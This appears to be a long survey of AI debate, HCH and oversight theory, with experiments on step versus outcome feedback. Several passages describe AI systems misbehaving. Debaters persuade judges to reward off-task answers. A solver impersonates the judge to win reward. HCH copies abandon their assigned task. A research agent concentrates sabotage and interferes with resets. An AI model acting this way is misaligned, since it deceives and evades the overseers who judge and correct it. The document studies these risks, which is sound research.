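One commenter points out that the judge can use both answers no matter which wins, for example by marking "4" as correct and then acting on Bob's plan. Collman replies that the verdict also affects what the system does in the future. He imagines a debate in a burning building about when to have lunch. Alice says there is a fire, and Bob says one o'clock would be best. The judge can escape no matter who wins, but picks Alice to encourage future warnings. Collman thinks hardly anyone would choose Bob, and he wouldn't want the values of anyone who did to have much influence.

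This reply works only if the judge believes the system is still learning. Collman accepts that capable debaters who knew training had ended would probably go back to answering questions if the effect on training was their only persuasive argument. The commenter suspects that they would keep the habit of not answering.

The judge could also be patient, reward the answer "4" and ask about extinction risk next. Collman replies that delay does harm. He very roughly estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second permanently out of reach, and that each second without progress on extinction risk loses far more in expectation. A debater could use this argument because it is true. But it seems a weak reason to break the rules if the next debate starts in five minutes, and it won't persuade a judge who doesn't value distant future lives in this way. Collman falls back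 on the claim that anyone who relies on the system must be confident that no persuasive argument exists, including ones nobody has thought of. This is a fair demand to make of a safety claim, but it also means that rebutting any particular argument Bob makes doesn't refute Collman.

Another commenter argues that a rational judge would realise if rewarding Bob was harmful and would refuse, so the judge would make a harmful choice only if the debaters had manipulated them.

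Collman largely agrees. He says that he never assumed perfectly rational judges and that every person has weaknesses a strong debater could exploit. He worries that an outside observer can't easily tell whether a judge had sound reasons to reward a non-answer or fell for a trick. A judge can also believe that ignoring questions is bad in general and still decide that the current case is an exception. If a second overseer reviews the verdict, the debaters have to persuade both. Collman's concession narrows the argument considerably, because the harm now comes from ordinary manipulation that has become harder to recognise.

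### Limiting what the AI can say

Collman thinks the most effective fix is to restrict questions to yes-or-no or multiple choice. A judge could still vote for the wrong option because of the consequences, but he thinks the restriction removes the problem in practice. In the discussion that abramdemski started, Vanessa Kosoy proposes a version in which one agent always argues for "yes" and the other for "no".

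Restricting answers to a fixed list suits questions whose possible answers are known in advance. "Which line causes this failure?" nearly qualifies, but no line number is right when the test itself is wrong. Collman warns that sometimes the only safe reply is to point out a mistake in the question. Designers can add "none of these" to the list, but that answer doesn't identify the mistake.

He also worries that reaching a complicated answer through many small questions would be too slow to compete with other systems. It may also be less safe than it looks. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) analyse an AI that can only choose from a list of answers its designers consider safe, and warn that these answers may become dangerous in combination. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possibilities, but their question has 1,024 possible answers.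 They could ask two AIs for 5 bits each, but the two halves might form a harmful message that neither AI could send alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the designers can score the first answer and finish with that AI before they ask the second. They also require each AI to care only about the reward for its next answer.

### Hiding the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, takes away the AI's reason to influence its readers. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions, the AI receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

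*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer *o* stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, and *S* is a scoring rule that pays most on average for an honest estimate, such as −(*F* − *o*)². Persuading a reader earns nothing, because the AI gets paid only when it has no readers.

Collman considers a similar arrangement for debate. When a person judges, the designers keep the verdict for training and throw away the winning answer. They use an answer only when the judge is an AI that predicts human verdicts. Bob can no longer argue that people will act on his plan if he wins, but he can still argue that a win will encourage useful plans in the future. Collman therefore thinks Bob still wins.

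The original design avoids this because it has no human judge for Bob to persuade. But it works only for questions that a machine can score later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. This produces useful answers only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can score this way.

### Changing the judge

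Collman also considers a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, whom he calls "Kant 2.0". A strong debater might persuade this judge to abandon their principles. The judge might also reward correct answers that are dangerous to publish, although a second, consequentialist judge could filter those out. Collman doubts that anyone could find a person who would always follow the rules.

Another option is a third AI that always argues for following the rules. If its arguments were reliably persuasive, the debaters would expect this and answer the question from the start. If they persuaded the judge only 30 per cent of the time, the third AI would sometimes hold the debaters to the question, but nobody could depend on it. Collman is more sympathetic to having the judge reward the direct answer with some probability and the more useful one otherwise, which would keep some training on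 the question that was asked.

He concludes that reliable answers from very capable debaters probably require a non-human judge, though he does not know how to build a suitable one. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a partial approach, where researchers train the judge on questions whose correct answers they already know. This training can penalise a judge for choosing Bob's plan over "4", but it can't show how the judge will behave when nobody knows the answer and the plan is far more valuable than any in training.

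### Judging one small claim at a time

In some forms of debate, the judge never rules on the whole argument. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in 2019, gives rules for one such form. Each debater makes an argument of at most 250 characters and objects to parts of the other's. If they disagree about an objection, it becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the last and narrowest dispute, and that verdict settles the whole debate.

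Collman expects question-ignoring to be less of a problem when the judge rules on a small claim. The judge may see the conclusion "break the rules" without the long argument that made it persuasive, and will then probably keep following the rules. Collman wouldn't rely on this against a superintelligent debater, even one limited to 1,000 characters.

Under the rules in Barnes and colleagues, the judge reads earlier rounds for context, so some of the wider argument can still affect the decision. The judge also decides whether a claim is more "accurate and helpful" with the objection or without it, and may make the same substitution with "helpful" as with "useful". Barnes and colleagues also found that 250-character messages were often too short to refer precisely to an unfamiliar idea, and dishonest debaters exploited this by later claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

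### The capital of France

A similar dispute arose on LessWrong about HCH, the idealised tree of copies of one person. A philosophy student had written a paper about questions that might turn some of the copies against their task, for example through a convincing argument for an extreme ideology. The student proposed defences that included a rulebook of subjects for the copies to refuse, limits on message length, and extra copies to check the others' work. The student assumed that without such questions, HCH would make an honest attempt at the task and then stop.

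A commenter objected that HCH might abandon its task even if nothing had corrupted it. If the person in HCH knew that outputting "42" would save the world and that any other output would doom it, they would output "42" even when asked for the capital of France, so a perfect copy would too.

The commenter distinguishes alignment with the task, which means reliably working on the assigned task in the most well-intentioned way, from alignment with the person, which means doing what that person would want. The two conflict whenever the person would not want the assigned work done, which can happen even if the world isn't doomed. For example, a good answer to the user's question might improve the world a little, while a good answer to another question would improve it a thousand times as much. A system that shares the user's values will then answer the other question. The user could ask HCH which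 question to ask next, but HCH would then choose both the questions and the answers.

The paper's author replied that HCH only has to be a first research assistant. It can be meek and work hard on whatever people ask, even if they ask the wrong thing. People would use it to help design a later system that deals with bad requests. The commenter had no objection to such an assistant but saw no argument that the method would produce one. The reason to trust HCH is that it imitates a trustworthy person, but a meek assistant would sometimes have to do things that person would not.

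The commenter argues that checking that every output is on topic would not solve this. A person who knew that only "42" could save the world, but was not allowed to write it, would try to convey it in some permitted way. The temptation might also appear suddenly, when the assistant could first do the research that people built it for and its answers began to have enormous consequences.

Ordinary training might still produce a fairly meek assistant. The commenter notes that the "person" in a real system would probably be a team with procedures and outside advice. If that team always stayed on task while producing the training data, a model could learn to do the same. The data would include no cases where the team had an overwhelming reason to stop, and the author agrees that a model might not generalise correctly to them.

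### What would count as evidence

Bob's plan, the burning building and the capital of France are all thought experiments. Collman asks how to test his argument without assuming its conclusion.

Many debate experiments can't show how often a debater would change the subject to win, because they don't allow it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater receives one of two opposing statements and instructions not to abandon it.

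In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, while a weaker AI judged whether each final answer was correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval with text that had nothing to do with mathematics. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, this did not happen, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one.

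The experiment supports Collman's view that what the players are rewarded for matters more than what they are told to do. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic was rewarded only when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Rewards could also produce better behavior than the instructions asked for. Kenton and colleagues told solvers to give wrong answers, but the solvers learned to ignore this and solve the problems.

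However, the debates kept the judge focused on the narrow question. This is mildly encouraging for task-specific questions, but the judge was an AI with no evident stake in the outcome, and a solution without a final answer in the required format received a penalty, so Bob's strategy would have failed for reasons unrelated to Collman's argument.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested how much instructions matter by removing advice to be sceptical from an AI judge's prompt. When a single adviser argued its case, the judge's score rose by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two debaters argued, it rose by at most 0.014, which could be chance. A larger judge's score barely changed in either setting. This fits Collman's suggestion that instructions may matter little once debaters are arguing. However, the judges were still assessing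 the same answers, and nothing in the test encouraged them to reward something else.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gives an AI judge two outputs, one that follows an instruction and one that departs from it but looks more polished. Researchers could adapt this design to test Collman's argument by using human judges and replacing the polish with information the judges would value. They could tell half the judges that their verdicts train the system and the other half that training is over. Collman's account predicts that non-answers will win more often in the first group, and more often still as the information becomes more valuable and the debaters more skilled. If judges in both groups kept choosing the direct answer and made a note of the other one, that would support the commenter who said they could use both. A stronger debater might still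 change the judges' verdicts with a better argument.

The dispute about HCH needs a different test. Researchers could train an assistant only on examples of people completing their assigned tasks, then give it tasks that those people say they would drop for something more important. If the assistant kept to the tasks, that would be some evidence for the paper's claim that imitation can produce a meek assistant. If it dropped them, the commenter's worry would apply to a system that people could build.

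## Formal results on errors over many steps

Given assumptions about where mistakes come from, mathematics can show how quickly they add up over a long task, which thought experiments about judges leave open.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent completes a task of *T* steps with probability *p*^*T*. At *p* = 0.99, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. It has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At *p* = 0.999, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so a tenfold reduction in the error rate allows tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate.

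The formula allows a rough comparison of the two designs. An agent that answers forty next-action questions with 99 per cent reliability succeeds 67 per cent of the time. A fixed sequence of three task-specific questions succeeds 73 per cent of the time if each answer is 90 per cent reliable, but only 66 per cent of the time if each is 87 per cent reliable. Asking fewer questions puts more work behind each answer, so it helps only if the answers don't become much less reliable.

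Errors at different steps are often not independent. Suppose the agent handles half its tasks perfectly and gets each step right with probability 0.98 on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 0.99, but it completes 57 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent, because its errors are concentrated in the harder half. Reliability can also fall as the history gets longer, in which case a figure measured on early steps is too high.

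Correcting errors changes the calculation more. If an agent catches nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the length of task it has an even chance of completing grows from 69 steps to 693. Voting among several copies of a model can have a similar effect. If an agent instead has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 20 per cent chance per step of getting back, it will be on track about 95 per cent of the time however long the task, since 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95. This second calculation suits the invoice program, where only the final code matters and the agent can undo a bad edit, but not an agent that sends emails, because it can't undo them.

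### How imitation leads to unfamiliar situations

Behaviour cloning trains a model on the next-action question by having it predict an expert's action in each situation recorded from the expert's work. All the examples come from situations that the expert reached. If the model makes a mistake the expert never makes, it enters a situation that was absent from training, where another mistake is more likely. For example, a repair agent that learned from expert programmers may never have seen a file that it broke itself.

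*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. Suppose the model has an average probability *ε* of disagreeing with the expert in the situations the expert reaches, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the model's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²*ε*. Roughly, the model could make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, with probability *ε* at each, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* remaining steps. With a 1 per cent error rate, the bound is 16 for 40 steps and 64 for 80 steps.

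Some problems really do show this quadratic growth. In one that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, with error rate *ε* when the previous item is correct. If it has to work from its own predictions, the expected number of mistakes is

*T*/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^(*T*+1)]/(4*ε*).

With *ε* = 0.01 and *T* = 40, that is about 6.4 mistakes, compared with 0.4 if every prediction started from a correct item.

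Their remedy is a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The model learns from the expert's demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task itself.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each situation the model reached.
4. The model retrains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

In the third step, the overseer answers the next-action question about the agent's own history. The bound becomes *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it.

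The bound follows from comparing a run in which the model performs the first *t* steps and the expert does the rest with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two runs differ only in who chooses a single action, which changes the expected cost by at most *u*, and only if the model and the expert disagree. Moving the handover from the beginning of the task to the end takes *T* of these comparisons, so the total difference is at most *uTε*.

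If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small. With *u* = 3, the bound for 40 steps and a 1 per cent error rate is 1.2 instead of 16. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. The procedure also takes a lot of the expert's time, because the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to *uT* and every round brings new situations to label.

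A designer who sets a short sequence of specific questions in advance reduces *T* but doesn't remove the problem, because each answer still becomes part of the next input. If the first answer names the wrong file, the model then has to look for a faulty line in a file that has none.

### When demonstrations are enough

Researchers long cited the gap between *T*² and *T* as a reason to have experts label a model's own attempts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain imitation can do much better than the older bound suggests. They study training with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models and penalizes each step by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this training fits the model to the expert's whole trajectories.

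For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the model's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8*R* log(2|Π|/*δ*)/*n*

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that the model could learn. The horizon does not appear. If a task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, then *R* = 1, and a longer task doesn't require more demonstrations unless it also calls for a larger set of policies. If every step can earn up to 1, *R* equals the horizon and the shortfall grows linearly.

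The proof is based on whether the model and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. The chance that they never disagree is the same whichever of them is acting, because they produce the same history until they disagree. A model that matches the expert's demonstrations from beginning to end will therefore rarely disagree with the expert when it acts alone. The older bound is still correct, but it assumes a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues work out how small the error becomes after *n* complete demonstrations.

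Their strongest result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own separately trained policy, log |Π| grows with the horizon, and the error again grows quadratically when every step earns a reward. This favours one model that answers the same next-action question at every step over a chain of separately trained specialists. However, a single model can also answer all of a designer's task-specific questions while sharing its parameters across steps.

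Foster and colleagues also prove that when the steps share parameters, expert labels on the model's own attempts cannot improve the worst case, even in tasks where recovery is easy. The labels still help when each step has a separate policy, and may help in practice for reasons the theorem does not cover. Experts who vary their actions are harder to imitate, since the shortfall then generally shrinks with 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. The results for language generation were similar but less clear.

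The theorem also requires that the model be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. That is a strong assumption if the expert relies on conversations the agent never saw, or if a small model is imitating a much larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that errors can grow with the horizon again in such cases. They compare the trained model with the best one it could have become. If training adds up a separate loss for each step, the trained model's squared distance from the expert can exceed the best model's by a factor proportional to the horizon. This applies to DAgger-style training too. They also describe a method that avoids the growth, but it is computationally impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can avoid the growth entirely, even for a simple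 class of models.

### What a learner can get from outcomes alone

Imitation needs an overseer who knows what to do. One who can only recognise good work must give feedback on either each step or the outcome. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that step feedback has a limited advantage if the training data cover enough situations, even though it provides *H* labels instead of one for a task of *H* steps.

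They consider a fixed collection of *n* past trajectories. Under outcome feedback, the learner sees only the total reward of each one, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_*H*. It can still estimate the individual rewards by choosing the reward model whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then passes these estimates to any method designed for step feedback. When the learner uses them to value a new policy, the error is at most of the order of

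*H*^(3/2) √(*C* log(*M*/*δ*)/*n*),

where *M* is the number of candidate reward models and *C* measures coverage. Outcome feedback may need more data, but the increase is a power of *H* and not exponential.

*C* is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the old data include that action there. Suppose a task has 40 steps with two possible actions at each. The old data come from random choices, and the new policy always takes the first action. If a situation consists only of the step number, each action the policy takes appears in half the old runs, so *C* = 2. The policy's complete sequence of actions would appear in only one random run in 2^40, or about a trillion, so a bound based on coverage of whole trajectories would contain 2^40 instead of 2.

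Jia and colleagues show that when different runs pass through the same situation, it is difficult for errors in the estimated rewards to go undetected by cancelling out, with one step rated too high and another too low. If many beginnings lead to that situation and many endings follow it, the errors in the beginnings can't cancel the errors in the endings in every combination. Some of the totals will therefore be wrong, which lets the learner correct its estimates.

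Language-model agents often lack this kind of overlap. Jia and colleagues point out that if a situation includes all the preceding text, covering every situation means covering every trajectory. In the 40-step example, *C* goes back up to 2^40. The next-action question normally comes with the full history, so the theorem offers little reassurance about using it. With a task-specific question that has a short input, such as one file and one failing test, many histories can lead to the same situation. That could keep *C* small, provided that the input contains everything relevant.

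Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how much harder it is to learn from outcome labels than from step labels. When the total reward is a sum, outcome labels add a factor of *H* that no algorithm can avoid. But when a task succeeds only if every step does, as in the *p*^*T* formula, the learner may need on the order of 2^*H* trajectories, even with good coverage and fully predictable actions. For example, if a lock has 40 two-position switches, a failed attempt with outcome feedback rules out only one of about a trillion combinations, while a single attempt with step feedback reveals the correct position of every switch.

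A short task can also be hard to learn from outcomes. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that collect their own data as they learn. They prove that outcome feedback is enough for a broad class of tasks. But they also construct two-step tasks in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the reward depends on more features.

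These results count trajectories but leave out the work of labelling them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a compliance assistant that goes through 12 steps of legal reasoning. For that assistant, step feedback takes 12 judgments per trajectory instead of one.

### Which estimate to reward

Overseers can also estimate step rewards from outcomes by restarting the agent at each step. Jia and colleagues prove that it matters whether overseers estimate the chance of success after an action, which Xi and colleagues call promise, or the change in that chance, which Xi and colleagues call progress.

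Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success at the start and can choose between two three-step routes. The chances in the table come from restarting the agent and letting it act as it currently does. On the hard route, it usually picks the wrong final action, but the right one always works.

| Route | Chance after each step | Total promise | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
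| Hard, with the right final action | 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Rewarding promise would train the agent to take the familiar route, which works 60 per cent of the time, while rewarding progress would train it to take the hard route and always succeed. Total progress equals the final chance of success minus the starting chance, so the agent maximises it by succeeding. Under promise, the agent is rewarded again at each step for prospects it already had. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding exact values of progress preserves the best policy whichever policy the restarts use, but rewarding promise can lead to a worse one. A judge who answers "Was this a good next action?" should therefore rate how much the action improved the chance of success, not how well the job is going.

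### Whether step feedback rules out shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of getting right answers in training that fails elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that outcome feedback encourages shortcuts and step feedback eliminates them. If so, designers have a strong reason to grade every step taken by an agent that will face unfamiliar situations.

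The argument against outcome feedback assumes that a shortcut predicts the training reward so well that genuine reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Training on outcomes then doesn't favour reasoning. If the shortcut works on a share *η* of all kinds of problem and causes an average error of at least *δ* on the rest, the overall error is at least (1 − *η*)*δ*, however many more problems of the same kind are added to the training data.

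The theorem about step feedback assumes most of what it concludes. It assumes that a model using the shortcut cannot produce steps that pass the check, and concludes that a model trained to pass the check will not use the shortcut. But a model could find the answer by a shortcut and then write plausible steps to match. Chen and colleagues reply that even an imperfect checker works if its blind spots differ from the model's shortcuts. That condition may not hold when the checker and the model are both language models with similar training.

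Outcome feedback can also teach a model about its steps. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's written reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct if the model predicts outcomes accurately, the input alone doesn't reveal the outcome, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. The last condition often fails for agents, which can undo a wrong action and still finish the task.

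The experiment by Chen and colleagues is more persuasive than their theorem. They altered the rules in 472 mathematics problems, for example by requiring addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. With outcome feedback, the most accurate of three models scored 79.2 per cent on the original problems and 43.6 per cent on the altered ones. With step feedback, it scored 81.1 and 73.4 per cent. The other two models' scores fell by 24 and 30 percentage points with outcome feedback and by about 11 with step feedback.

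This is good evidence that step feedback can help when the rules change, at least for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But the altered rules also make a wrong step unusually easy to identify. "Does this line add before it multiplies?" is a task-specific question with a definite answer. The experiment doesn't show that a judge asking whether an agent's action was good would block shortcuts equally well.

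The result is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem about outcome feedback, which requires the training data to cover whatever the new policy will do. Examples of ordinary arithmetic don't cover problems with different rules.

### Limiting the damage from each decision

Another approach is to expect an agent to make mistakes and limit the harm they can do before retraining corrects them. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses this approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch takes its low-stakes condition from Christiano, who calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage.

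Let *ρ* be the most value that a single decision can lose, and *k* the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The setting is low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the system then loses at most on the order of *ρk*√*T* more value over *T* decisions than an aligned system would.

For example, suppose a decision can lose at most 1 unit and retraining happens every 10 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on total loss is 1,000 units over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 units over a million. The bound on average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01 because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

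Debate won't provide perfect feedback. If it leaves the system wrong in a fraction *ε*′ of cases, the bound gains a second term, *ρε*′*T*. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this term adds 100 units over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 units over a million, which is as much as the first term. Over longer periods, the second term is larger than the first, because retraining can't remove errors that the feedback fails to detect.

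The agent in the sketch does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Every action is debated before a simulated human judge, on the question "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" The agent is retrained on the results every *k* steps.

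Debates about the finished paper cover different questions, such as whether it contains untrue claims. The developers use the paper only if it passes several separate debates. The sketch applies the next-action question to many small decisions inside a closed environment, and task-specific questions to the one product that leaves it. A paper can mislead readers without containing a false statement, and debates about the actions behind it may catch some problems that the task-specific questions miss.

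The safety case also depends on *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being bad. If *Z* is 10, sabotage is possible in roughly one run in nine million. But the same average error rate could come from 999 flawless runs and one in which every action is bad, and an agent that wanted to sabotage the research would have reason to concentrate its errors in this way. The sketch relies on frequent retraining to catch such an agent, and on resets to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs. According to the sketch, the agent might still interfere with the resets, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model.

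The sketch does not define what counts as an action. Treating each command as an action makes *ρ* small but requires a very large number of debates, while treating a whole experiment as one action requires fewer debates but lets each mistake do more harm. Under any definition, the bound gives little protection against an agent that can cause a disaster with a single command.

### Where real agents depart from the theorems

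None of these theorems includes a variable for the wording of the overseer's question. They apply to the choice between generic and task-specific questions only through things the wording may affect, such as the number of steps, the length of the input and whether someone can undo a mistake.

The theorems on imitation and on step and outcome feedback also assume that the agent can't control the source of feedback. In these theorems, rewards follow a fixed rule, perhaps with random noise, and the agent is judged against the expert's answer in whatever state it has reached. A real agent may be able to edit the tests that score it or mislead the person who judges it. Even an honest agent can make the expert's job harder. Late in a repair that has gone badly, the expert has to understand dozens of confused edits before suggesting the next edit, and DAgger's bound does not account for this added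 difficulty.

In most of these models, the environment also stays the same, so an action has the same chances of each result in training and in use. Real agents work with software that changes and people who react to the agents' actions. They also decide when a job is finished, while the theorems generally fix the number of steps. A fixed number of steps leaves out errors such as an invoice agent stopping before it runs the other tests.

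Finally, the bounds describe worst cases and may be uninformative about a particular model. The horizon-free bound from Foster and colleagues contains log |Π|. If every possible setting of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, the bound guarantees nothing about a task worth 1 unit until the model has been trained on about 600 billion demonstrations. Finer measures of a model's complexity can reduce that number, but someone would have to calculate them for that model.

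## Experiments that grade each reasoning step

The theorems about step feedback assume that someone can judge whether a step was right. Since 2022, researchers have tried to produce such judgments, first for school mathematics and later for agents that use tools.

### How a process reward model works

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of work. To build one, developers first split solutions into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their solver, the model that writes the solutions, to put each step on its own line so that a program could separate the steps.

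Each step then needs a label. People can supply it, but *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) points out that this takes experts and is hard to scale. The cheaper method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) calls Monte Carlo estimation, labels a step without anyone reading it. A model finishes the solution many times from that step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75.

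Developers then train a language model to predict the labels. The model estimates the probability that each step in a new solution is correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. Four steps at 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97 give a score of 0.56. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions, but using the lowest step score instead made little difference. An outcome reward model, by contrast, is trained only on whether final answers were right.

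A scorer of either type can rank finished solutions so the system can return the best one. It can also supply the reward when developers train the solver further. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a solver this way, applying the scorer one step at a time. At each step, the solver proposed 96 candidates, the scorer picked the best, and the solver continued from there until it gave an answer or had written 15 steps. The solver then trained on the resulting solutions.

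This comes close to next-action oversight, because the same judge picks every next step. But it may not be the best way to use a scorer. When Uesato and colleagues used a scorer only to select answers, picking the best step each time gave an error rate 1 to 2 percentage points higher than picking among finished solutions.

### Two early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples and then trained on those of its own attempts that reached the right final answer. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer.

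The two versions got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 22.3 per cent with imitation and 23.5 per cent with training on final answers. But among solutions with the right answer, people found a wrong step in 11.4 per cent of those from the version trained by imitation and 19.8 per cent of those from the version trained on final answers. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly reached 12, but on the way it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

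These reasoning figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent figure falls to 7.9 per cent if both raters have to see an error and rises to 31.7 per cent if one is enough. The imitator's range is 4.8 to 18.0 per cent.

Uesato and colleagues also had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training a process reward model. When this reward model chose among the imitator's attempts, the reasoning error fell from 11.4 to 3.5 per cent. But a reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 4.4 per cent. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn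 that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

An overseer can also use a scorer to identify which answers need attention. Withholding the 30 per cent of answers that the step scorer rated lowest cut the error rate among the rest from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much larger experiment on harder competition problems, using models based on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A scorer trained on these labels picked one of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, and its pick was correct for 78.2 per cent of them. A scorer trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the step scorer as the number of attempts grew.

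However, the two scorers had learned from different data. The outcome scorer had trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the labellers had mostly seen convincing wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with the big step scorer in place of the human labellers. They trained small scorers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. One group got a label for each step up to the first error, another got the big scorer's label for the whole solution, and a third got a label based on checking the final answer. The scorers trained on step labels did best at every training set size. This is the cleanest evidence that judging smaller pieces helps, at least for ranking solutions to mathematics problems.

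They also tested the large scorers on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that came out after the model's original training data was collected. Each scorer picked from 100 attempts per question.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
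| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On the three AP exams, the outcome scorer did worse than a simple vote among the attempts, while the step scorer did better. This is encouraging for step feedback under distribution shift, but the shift was modest, since most of these questions also call for a calculation with one right answer. Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage when they tested their grade-school models on pre-algebra, where all the models got 60 to 70 per cent of the problems wrong, whatever feedback they had received. Unlike the exam test, however, theirs compared solvers rather than scorers.

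### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver to get high scores from their scorer. That kind of training rewards a solver for finding steps that the scorer wrongly rates highly, which is a form of reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives this as a reason for not using learned reward models, for either steps or outcomes, on reasoning tasks. The other reason was the expense of repeatedly retraining a scorer as the solver learns to exploit it. DeepSeek instead used a program that compared final answers with known ones or ran code against tests, and added a second reward for formatting. During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

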